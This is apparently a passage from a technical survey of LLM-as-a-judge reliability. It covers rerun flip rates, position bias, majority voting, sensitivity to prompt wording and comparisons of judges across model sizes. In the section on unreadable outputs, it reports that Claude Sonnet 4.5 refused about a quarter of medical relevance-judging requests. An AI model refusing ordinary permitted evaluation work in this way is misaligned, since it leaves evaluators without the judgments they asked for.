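As in Yagubyan's study, all the instability was in a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed 40 percent of the time.

The paper calls the flip rate a property of the judge, but Haiku's rate varied widely. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts it was 2.9 percent, about 20 times the rate in the main study. The pilot compared two Gemini models with each other, while the main study compared each model with an old version of GPT-4, which may have made the main study's choices easier. The study also left the provider's caching on, so some reruns may have returned stored verdicts. Norman and colleagues disabled caching,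 and in their tests Haiku ranked only 11th of 17 judges for repeatability on MT-Bench, with a score that implies its runs disagreed on 3 or 4 percent of items.

The parse failure rate of about 24 percent mentioned earlier comes from Gemini's outputs in the same pilot. Many of the failed outputs ran past the 4,096-token limit. According to the paper, the model may have been repeating itself, perhaps because its reasoning allowance was set to the minimum. The pilot's flip rates for Gemini cover only the verdicts that parsed. In the main study, which used a schema, at least 99.8 percent of verdicts were valid.

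On MT-Bench, the judges scored answers one at a time, from 1 to 10. The rate at which a rerun changed which of two models was ahead ranged from 0.7 percent for Haiku to 14.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6 on first-turn questions. Gemini gave an average score of 9.58, so many models were nearly tied and a one-point change was enough to alter their order.

### Stable rankings from unstable verdicts

Gemini's unstable verdicts barely affected how it ranked the models. The best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on both pairwise benchmarks, although two models in the middle swapped places in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval.

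Rerunning the judge changes a model's win rate less than using a different sample of prompts does. With D = 0.049 and 500 prompts, the standard deviation from reruns is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points from drawing a different 500 prompts when the win rate is near 50 percent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reached a similar conclusion by resampling its data. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate, and the same number would have been unresolved even if the judge had not varied between runs.

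Averaging doesn't keep models with close scores in the same order from run to run. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36 percent of them, because two models were almost tied for fifth place. Yes-or-no counts can have a similar problem near a pass mark. If the pass mark is 80 percent and a system's true yes rate under the judge is 80.1 percent, even a very stable judge may pass the system on one run and fail it on the next.

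These results come from hosted models of undisclosed size, so they are weak evidence about the flip rate of a small judge on a private machine. The averaging formula applies to any judge whose changes are independent from text to text. If a provider updated its hardware between two runs, many verdicts might shift together, and the count would change more than the formula predicts.

### Repeatable and biased

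Norman and colleagues offer better evidence on small and mid-sized models, though their judges also compared pairs of answers. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and reran 17 of them three to five times with the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, described earlier as almost perfectly repeatable but the most position-biased judge, had an alpha of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the answer in position A, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

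Results on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, show how little repeatability says about accuracy:

| Judge | Alpha across reruns | Verdict changes when answers swap places | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.906 | 16% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25% | 0.28 |

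Qwen and Opus were almost equally repeatable, but Opus was far more accurate. Qwen was much more repeatable than Llama, which is about nine times its size, but it was no more accurate.

Position bias may make a judge's verdicts more consistent across repeated runs. If the answer shown first gets a large bonus to its score, the two answers' scores are far apart on most pairs, and small numerical changes can't reverse the verdict. A judge of single texts that is strongly biased towards yes could be stable for the same reason.

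JudgeBench is a safer guide here than MT-Bench because of the mismatch over ties in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70 if there were two equally common labels, but the reported kappa is 0.511. If humans marked about 15 percent of all items as ties and the judge marked none, that would be enough to explain the difference. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge's raw agreement of 0.956 and kappa of 0.898 are roughly consistent.

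### What a majority vote recovers

A common remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often this matches the judge's usual verdict, the one it would give more than half the time.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | >99% |
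| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 76% |

Voting works quickly where it is least needed. A text that splits the judge 55 to 45 remains uncertain even after 51 runs.

Yagubyan's pairwise results follow this pattern. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. A majority vote of three runs matched it about 90 percent of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95 percent of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, the vote needed 15 runs to reach 90 percent and did not reach 95 percent even with 50. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the votes were drawn from the same 50 runs that determined the majority.

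The usual verdict may still be wrong. If a judge calls the goldfish myth correct in 70 percent of runs, a single run gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 runs does so only 8 percent of the time. Voting raises accuracy on texts that the judge usually gets right and lowers it on the others. Yagubyan describes a flip rate of 13.6 percent as 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per 100 questions, but the study had no answer key, so it could show only that a run differed from the usual verdict.

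In *Rating Roulette*'s test on single summaries, taking the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than using a single run, by 2.3 points for Llama, 2.5 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Qwen3. Llama's gain is close to its standard deviation between runs and could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's and Qwen3's gains are about four and five times their standard deviations.

If a judge answers with one token and each label is a single token, voting over many sampled runs gives the same verdict as one run at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), because both return the higher-scoring label. Voting can change the verdict if the judge reasons first. Greedy decoding follows one reasoning text, which may end in a verdict that most other texts would not reach. Repeated sampling can find the more common verdict, which may be why the two reasoning models in *Rating Roulette* gained from voting.

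Switching from single runs to majority voting also changes the number of yeses, even if the judge and the texts stay the same. In the earlier example with 100 statements, single runs at temperature 1 returned 64 yeses on average and greedy decoding returned 80. Taking the majority of 11 runs on each statement would give about 77.

Polling several different judges doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how 26 models and three trained examiners graded essays from a mock Thai bar exam. The grading rules did not cover answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two models gave scores in or near the 6-to-8 range, and none consistently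 matched the third examiner. A majority vote would have hidden the examiners' disagreement.

If only the yes rate matters, money is often better spent on judging more texts than on repeating runs. Suppose the true yes rate is about 72 percent, two runs disagree on 10 percent of texts, and the budget allows 1,000 calls. Judging 1,000 texts once gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Judging 200 texts five times each and averaging gives 2.8 points, because using fewer texts loses more precision than the reruns add. A second run on a few hundred texts is enough to estimate the disagreement rate. Further runs make sense when there are no more texts to judge, or when the verdict on each text matters.

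## Reworded prompts

Two teams asking a judge the same question will seldom phrase it identically, and the difference in wording can change the verdict. Rerunning the judge won't reveal this because the instruction stays the same. Researchers call this effect prompt sensitivity, but they use the term for several kinds of prompt change that ought to affect a judge differently.

### Paraphrase, format and criterion

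The table rewrites the goldfish judge's instruction in five ways. The first two instructions come from JudgeSense, and the others are invented.

| Change | Instruction | Right answer for the goldfish myth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only. | NO |
| Paraphrase | Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO. | NO |
| Order of labels | Is this statement factually correct? Answer NO or YES only. | NO |
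| Format of labels | Is this statement factually correct? Options: A. Correct. B. Not correct. | B |
| Negation | Is this statement factually incorrect? Answer YES or NO only. | YES |
| Criterion | Is this statement correct in every detail and without exception? Answer YES or NO only. | NO |

A paraphrase keeps both the question and the labels, so a consistent judge returns the same verdict. Changing the order or format of the labels also keeps the question, but the evaluator may have to translate the answers before comparing them, here by reading B as NO. Changing the criterion changes the question. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" is true at sea level but not on a mountain, so a good judge might accept it under the original instruction and reject it under the new criterion.

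Answers to the negated question need translating too, because YES now means that the statement is wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier version of their benchmark. One factuality template asked whether a response contained errors, and the scoring compared the raw labels, so a judge that answered both this question and the original correctly was counted as inconsistent. With this template included, every judge had nearly the same flip rate, which suggested a fault in the benchmark. Even after translation, a negated question partly tests whether a model can handle negation, and the current version of the benchmark has no negated questions.

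A single rewrite often changes several things, as Yagubyan's did when it added step-by-step instructions. It can also be hard to tell a paraphrase from a new criterion. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a chatbot's reply was "understandable" in one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. A clumsy reply could be understandable without being clear and easy to comprehend. Three annotators rated how far pairs of these prompts set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

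### Two wordings, each sent twice

Bellibatlu and colleagues took their 880 items from existing collections with human labels: 250 factuality statements, 250 summaries to rate from 1 to 5 for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a medical query, and 130 pairs of chatbot answers to compare for quality. Each task has five prompt templates. Each judge receives every item in two of them, and receives each wording twice. All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature 0. The loss from rewording is repeat agreement minus paraphrase agreement, which is the earlier measure with its sign reversed.

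| Task | Labels | Judges counted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | YES, NO | 24 | 0.057 |
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Coherence, reduced to two classes | 4–5, 1–3 | 19 | 0.074 |
| Preference | A, B | 20 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | A, B | 24 | 0.034 |

Most judges repeated their factuality verdicts almost perfectly, so a loss of 0.057 means rewording changed the verdict on about 6 statements in 100. The loss for coherence was three times as large, mainly because a five-point scale records small shifts that two labels would hide. When the ratings were reduced to two classes, the loss was only about a third larger than for factuality. The smaller losses on two-label tasks are therefore weaker evidence of stability than they appear.

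Losses on factuality ranged from 0.012 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.140 for Magistral Small, with Gemini 3.7 Flash losing 0.016 and Llama 3.1 8B losing 0.114. Llama gave different verdicts under the two wordings on 29 of the 250 statements, so at least 29 of its 500 verdicts were wrong. Those changes would raise the yes rate by nearly 12 points if they all went from NO to YES, but would hardly move it if they were split evenly between the two directions.

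### How unreadable outputs enter the score

On factuality, 17 of the 25 judges produced no malformed output. Qwen3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.4 percent, which lowered its repeat agreement to 0.852 because malformed outputs also count as disagreements in that measure.

If both wordings produce unreadable outputs on the same items, those items lower paraphrase agreement and repeat agreement equally, so they don't affect the loss. If one wording produces more of them, the loss rises even though no verdict has changed. Suppose a judge always reaches the same verdicts, but its output is unreadable for 10 percent of items under wording B and for none under wording A. Then paraphrase agreement is 0.90, average repeat agreement is 0.95, and the loss is 0.05.

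Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem when judging relevance. It gave unreadable output on 32.7 percent of attempts under one set of wordings and 12.2 percent under the other. It also refused about a quarter of the requests, perhaps because the passages were medical. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that its loss of 0.158 is not evidence about wording. They note that two of the relevance templates don't tell the judge to give only a letter.

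### Three sizes of Qwen3

Three of the judges are Qwen3 models of different sizes from the same generation. The losses below do not always equal the difference between the two agreement figures, because the loss for pairwise tasks uses only one order of the two texts.

| Task | Size | Agreement between wordings | Repeat agreement | Loss | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 8B | 0.852 | 0.912 | 0.060 | 0.8% |
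| | 14B | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.042 | 0.6% |
| | 32B | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.044 | 0.0% |
| Coherence | 8B | 0.560 | 0.728 | (0.168) | 0.8% |
| | 14B | 0.576 | 0.780 | (0.204) | 0.0% |
| | 32B | 0.704 | 0.976 | 0.272 | 0.0% |
| Relevance | 8B | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.032 | 8.2% |
| | 14B | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 2.8% |
| | 32B | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.036 | 0.7% |
| Preference | 8B | 0.769 | 0.827 | (0.065) | 11.2% |
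| | 14B | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.050 | 6.4% |
| | 32B | 0.954 | 0.996 | 0.027 | 0.0% |

The losses in parentheses can't be interpreted because repeat agreement was below 0.90. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from the other losses that size did not predict stability within this model family. The 14B and 32B models were practically tied on factuality, and the 14B model had the smallest loss on relevance.

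That conclusion applies only to the loss, the part of the disagreement attributed to wording. Raw agreement between wordings rose with size on all four tasks, and so did repeat agreement. Raw agreement measures how often a reworded instruction returns the same verdict, and by that measure the 32B model was clearly the best of the three. The loss did not improve steadily with size, and it is hard to see in the smaller models because their verdicts changed so often even when the same wording was repeated.

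### Noise that hides sensitivity

A model can have a small loss from rewording and still give inconsistent ratings. Through one provider, DeepSeek V4 Flash's coherence ratings agreed on 62.8 percent of items between wordings and on 63.0 percent between identical prompts, a loss of 0.002. Rewording seems to have little effect only because 37 percent of the ratings changed even when the prompt stayed the same.

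The same thing happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks on its own. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On factuality, agreement between wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900, but repeat agreement fell further, from 1.000 to 0.910, so the loss shrank from 0.044 to 0.010. On coherence, the loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. The judge's measured sensitivity to wording fell even though its answers became less consistent across both wordings and repeats. This was one model in one harness, but it is a good reason to repeat the measurement in the software that will run the judge.

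Leaving out the noisiest results can also change the average loss, because the loss is calculated partly from repeat agreement. Including them lowers the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158 and leaves factuality at 0.057.

### Related judges and unchecked wordings

Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they may share a weakness that would then count seven times. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore group judges by company when they test whether the average loss exceeds 0.02. Factuality and coherence pass this test, but preference and relevance pass only if every judge is treated as independent.

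An earlier version of the study used three judges from Anthropic and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges the two matter about equally, and the researchers have retracted the claim. They withdrew the whole version after review, partly because of the negated template. Its 75 items were also written into the code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks, and the better answer always came first in the pairwise tasks, so a judge that always chose A would get a perfect score.

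The rebuilt benchmark also had faults before release. At one stage, correct and incorrect statements alternated, and the rule that assigned templates to items followed the same pattern, so the pair of templates revealed the answer. The researchers found this by checking how well a program with no understanding could score.

No independent reviewer has checked that the two templates in each of the 40 pairs require the same judgment. An automated audit confirms that each pair uses the same labels in the same direction, but it can't show that "fact-check the statement below" and "is the following statement accurate?" set the same standard. If they set different standards, some of the 0.057 is a reasonable response to that difference.

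### Nine forms of one question

Changing a prompt's form can affect the answer far more than paraphrasing it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether courts can use language models to find a word's ordinary meaning, an idea some American judges and scholars have taken up. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, each of which depended on the meaning of a word such as "accessory", and asked whether the policyholder was covered. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included both base and chat models. The verdict was yes or no, whichever had the higher total probability as the first token.

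Under the plain question, six models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of them gave the same answer to all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, always answered "not covered". In JudgeSense, however, the same model gave each label to more than a third of the factuality statements. Whether a model gives a constant answer therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and readout, and a test on one task will not rule out the problem on another.

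The nine forms of the question reversed the order of "yes or no", added "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order. The researchers translated each answer into "covered" or "not covered". In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the nine forms produced both verdicts.

The nine forms also reveal which models repeat one word. A model that always says "yes" and always picks A would return "covered" under five forms and "not covered" under the other four for every dispute. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct's answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

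Some forms are not a fair test because they are hard for people too, such as "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" When asked whether it disagreed that John was covered, the model gave a verdict that was in the minority among its nine 61 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the question ended in "no or yes". GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms in 125 disputes. But simple changes also had large effects on some models. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with changed from "covered" to "not covered".

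### Prompts that different people write

JudgeSense's templates all come from one team and resemble each other. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*. They gave the same guidelines to 15 researchers and 15 language models and asked each to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. After discarding unusable contributions, they had 24 prompts each for yes-or-no, graded and pairwise judging. They compared three judges' verdicts at temperature 0 with official human labels. The table gives the average kappa for the yes-or-no prompts and its standard deviation across prompts.

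| Judge | Prompts by models: average | Standard deviation | Prompts by people: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Who wrote the prompts mattered about as much as which model was the judge. Mistral 7B nearly matched GPT-4o with prompts written by models, but both did much worse with prompts written by people, which used more varied language.

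Arabzadeh and Clarke's variances don't support their descriptions of GPT-4o as highly consistent and of yes-or-no judging as less sensitive to prompts than graded judging. GPT-4o varied more than the two small models on the yes-or-no prompts that people wrote. Kappa varied less for graded judging than for yes-or-no judging, although the small models' graded kappas were so close to zero that they had little room to vary.

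A standard deviation of 0.31 is also suspiciously large for an average of 0.27. Unless some prompts reached a kappa above about 0.6, others must have scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Reversed labels or a parsing fault could produce negative scores, and neither has much to do with how a model responds to a paraphrase.

### When wording changes how strict a judge is

Rewording a prompt can shift a judge's threshold without changing how well it tells good texts from bad. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the scoring rules identical and changed only the surrounding tone, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to "I would be incredibly grateful". The tone had little effect on most of their eight judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been scoring passages more generously than the human assessors, became stricter when the prompt was either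 rude or very deferential, and its kappa with the human labels rose by about 0.05 in both cases. Zhang and Li attribute the gain to the strictness of the human assessors. The same shift would have lowered agreement with more generous assessors.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that longer prompts with examples and detailed rules barely changed the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts but reduced leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, by 28.9 percentage points. The judges had the reference answer and were right 96.5 percent of the time, so the shift affected few verdicts. If 3.5 percent of verdicts are wrong and 28.9 percent of those errors change from wrong acceptances to wrong rejections, the yes rate falls by 2 × 0.035 × 0.289, or about 2 percentage points. For a judge that is wrong 20 percent of the time,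 the same shift would lower the yes rate by nearly 12 points.

An evaluator can also deliberately make the criterion stricter or looser. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked judges whether records of AI coding sessions met specific requirements. One version of the prompt allowed equivalent wording, and another required the record to meet each requirement explicitly and completely. The strict prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5 27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points. A strict instruction helps only if the judge would otherwise be too lenient.

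Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence is thin, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models compared, yet its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. The comparison also used only about 170 coding items, so changes of a few points could be chance.

### Is sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored four open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Then they let the models write their answers freely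 and had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether each one matched the correct answer. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

This agrees with the evidence on first-token readouts and strict parsers. Stable accuracy also doesn't require a language model as the scorer. On MATH, where the conventional scoring program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, accuracy was about as stable as when Gemini did the scoring.

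Rewording the prompt still changes some answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and on 27 percent of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay level despite these changes because gains and losses cancel out.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that replacing a rigid scorer with a language model moves the problem to the judge. Gemini was given only one judging instruction per benchmark, so the experiment could not show how rewording it would affect the verdicts. JudgeSense tests rewording with a strict parser and finds that verdicts do change, which is compatible with the stability that Hua and colleagues observed. That stability also may not extend to judging without a reference, since matching an answer to a reference is among the easier tasks for a judge.

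Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, add that many experiments use prompts that barely state the task. They tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on ten minimal prompts and ten full prompts, which described the task and listed the labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts but only 2 to 3 percent across the full ones. On some classification tasks, however, the full prompts increased the variation, mostly for plain models. Adding two worked examples per label reduced the variation most consistently.

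### Averaging over several wordings

If no wording is clearly the right one, an evaluator can use several and combine the verdicts. Suppose the yes rate varies between acceptable wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Averaging over five independently chosen wordings reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8 points, but requires five times as many model calls.

An evaluator who needs only the overall rate can divide the texts at random among the five wordings and judge each text once. This reduces the uncertainty due to wording by the same factor as judging every text with all five, without extra calls. To compare two systems fairly, both systems' answers to a given question should be judged with the same wording. Each text's verdict still depends on a single wording, so anyone who needs verdicts on individual texts has to judge each text with all five.

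Subasic and colleagues tested averaging over prompt wordings, using five judges and five wordings per task. On four yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, the average Fleiss' kappa across wordings was between 0.26 and 0.39. These low values may partly reflect unbalanced labels, since the original wording matched the majority of the five on 94.7 percent of yes-or-no items. They therefore advise against using several wordings on yes-or-no tasks. That advice suits someone who can tolerate about 5 changed verdicts in 100, but not someone comparing two systems 3 points apart.

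For three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues also measured how well the combined scores correlated with people's. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.49 for the original wording, 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of five wordings, and 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score among them. Keeping only items on which more than half the wordings agreed raised it to 0.55 to 0.63, but did so by dropping the items on which the judge was least consistent. They did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging each item several times.

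To save money, they trained a small classifier to predict which items need all five wordings. They estimated that this costs about twice as much as using a single wording, but they applied the classifier's success rate on stable items to every item. In their tasks with more than two labels, the original wording did not match a majority on 56 percent of items, and the classifier sends 85 percent of such items on for more verdicts. Including these brings the cost to about three times that of a single wording.

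Averaging over wordings, like taking a majority vote over reruns, cannot remove an error that they all share. If a judge's yes rate is 6 points too high on average across wordings, adding more wordings brings the result closer to that inflated rate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of different models, whose average converges on their shared error. Wordings sent to a single model have even more in common than different models do.

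Results from wordings that set different criteria should not be averaged together. If a model accepts 60 percent of texts under a strict instruction and 80 percent under a lenient one, the mean of 70 percent does not measure how many texts meet either standard.

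## Comparisons across model sizes

A bigger model is the obvious remedy for errors that averaging over wordings can't remove. It is hard to measure how much size helps, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too.

### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

A fair comparison uses several sizes of model from the same family and generation, with the same texts, prompt, token limit, numerical precision and parser. Precision matters because people often compress a large model to fit on their hardware while running a small one uncompressed.

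Training differences can outweigh size. In *SLMJURY*'s ten-token verdicts, Qwen3 1.7B was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. Even comparing models within a single family doesn't completely isolate the effect of size, since a developer may train its smallest models differently.

People also mistake the effect of reasoning mode for the effect of size. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The models chose the better of two answers and judged each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the RewardBench labels.

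| Category | 0.6B | 0.6B thinking | 1.7B | 1.7B thinking | 4B | 4B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Average | 51.9 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size, and moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added about 12. Comparing the 1.7B model with thinking to the 4B model without it would therefore show almost no effect of size. On the Reasoning items, the smaller model would score 10 points higher.

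It's unclear whether the smaller thinking model is also cheaper, because the paper's estimates of computing cost assign the same input cost to all three sizes, which can't be right.

### Sixteen judges with the answer supplied

*SLMJURY* has the most detailed results on small judges. Laddha and colleagues had two student models answer 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks, which gave every judge 64,824 answers to mark in each setting. The prompt contained the question, the student's answer and a reference answer, so the judge only had to check whether the student's final answer matched the reference. A separate program produced the correct labels by comparing the answers.

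In the quick setting, the judge could write up to ten tokens and replied with one word. In the other setting, it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens before answering. The table shows two of the four model families. "Readable" is the percentage of outputs in which the parser found a verdict, and unreadable outputs count as errors.

| Judge | Ten tokens: accuracy | Ten tokens: readable | 8,192 tokens: accuracy | 8,192 tokens: readable |
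|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9 | 98.1 | 76.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 100.0 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 94.0 | 65.5 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.8 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 99.8 |
| Always "Correct" | 68.4 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 100.0 |

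The last row is a program that always prints "Correct". Weighted by the size of each benchmark, the stronger student got 78.4 percent of the questions right and the weaker one 58.4 percent, so this program would be right 68.4 percent of the time. Qwen3 0.6B did slightly worse than that with ten tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B did worse in both settings.

On GSM8K, 89 percent of the students' answers were right, but Llama 3.2 1B's quick verdicts were only 31.5 percent accurate. It can't have accepted more than about 35 percent of the right answers, so it must have leaned heavily towards "Incorrect" rather than simply guessing.

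Within each column, the Qwen3 models can be compared fairly across sizes, but the Llama models come from two different releases. Comparing the two settings is harder, because the prompt changes along with the token limit. For Qwen3, the longer setting also turns on thinking and raises the temperature from 0 to 0.6, so the 14B model's loss of 1.6 points could come from any of these changes.

Results also differ greatly between subjects, which the overall averages don't show. Below are the quick verdicts of two models of similar size, one generation apart, next to the share of answers that were right.

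| Benchmark | Always "Correct" | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| GSM-Plus (altered versions of GSM8K) | 69.7 | 97.2 | 94.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 85.1 | 60.8 | 87.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.7 | 60.0 | 87.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 61.4 | 55.4 | 79.4 |
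| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.0 | 64.4 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 60.2 | 56.4 | 85.9 |

Qwen2.5 7B was excellent at marking mathematics and worse than the constant program at everything else. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training concentrated on mathematics. But it scored 85.9 percent on ARC-Easy when it was allowed to reason before answering, so it could mark these answers and failed only when it had to reply at once.

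### A ceiling that may belong to the answer key

The most accurate single judge in *SLMJURY* was Phi-4 with ten tokens, at 89.55 percent. HellaSwag accounted for 31 percent of the answers and 61 percent of Phi-4's errors. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores on HellaSwag to its need for common sense, but this is doubtful because the prompt includes the letter of the correct option.

Errors in the labels may also have limited the scores. When allowed to reason, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2 and 79.7 percent on HellaSwag. It would be odd for such different models to reach almost the same limit on a matching task. The program that produced the labels had to find each student's final choice in free text. Wherever it picked the wrong letter, a judge that read the answer correctly would have lost a point.

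Two other results fit this explanation. A majority vote of three top judges gained only 0.06 points over Phi-4 alone, because the judges shared most of their mistakes. In most of those mistakes, the judges accepted answers that the program had labelled as wrong. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may mislabel a small fraction of answers. If that fraction is large on HellaSwag, the strongest judges are more accurate than their scores indicate, and labelling errors partly explain why scores level off as models get larger.

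Taken at face value, Phi-4's errors imply a sensitivity of about 94 percent and a specificity of about 79 percent, for an acceptance gap near 0.74. Its count of correct answers would be 2 to 3 percentage points too high. Two judges with equal accuracy can overcount by quite different amounts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked answers with 96.7 and 96.5 percent accuracy, but accepting wrong answers accounted for 86 percent of GLM's errors and 54 percent of Haiku's. As a result, GLM's count is about 2.4 points too high and Haiku's about 0.3.

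### When reasoning helps a judge

*SLMJURY* tested 13 judges both with reasoning and with quick verdicts. Eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on the general benchmarks with reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's score on WinoGrande from 71.4 to 94.6 percent but lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score on GSM-Plus from 96.0 to 85.5 percent. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B's new errors clustered on solutions with partly sound working and a wrong final answer, which suggests that the judge followed the student's argument instead of checking the result.

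Jayarao and colleagues report a 10-point gain from thinking, which seems to conflict with this result, but their main test supplied no reference answer, so the judges had more to work out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had a reference answer too, and lowering their reasoning effort reduced accuracy only from 96.5 to 96.4 percent.

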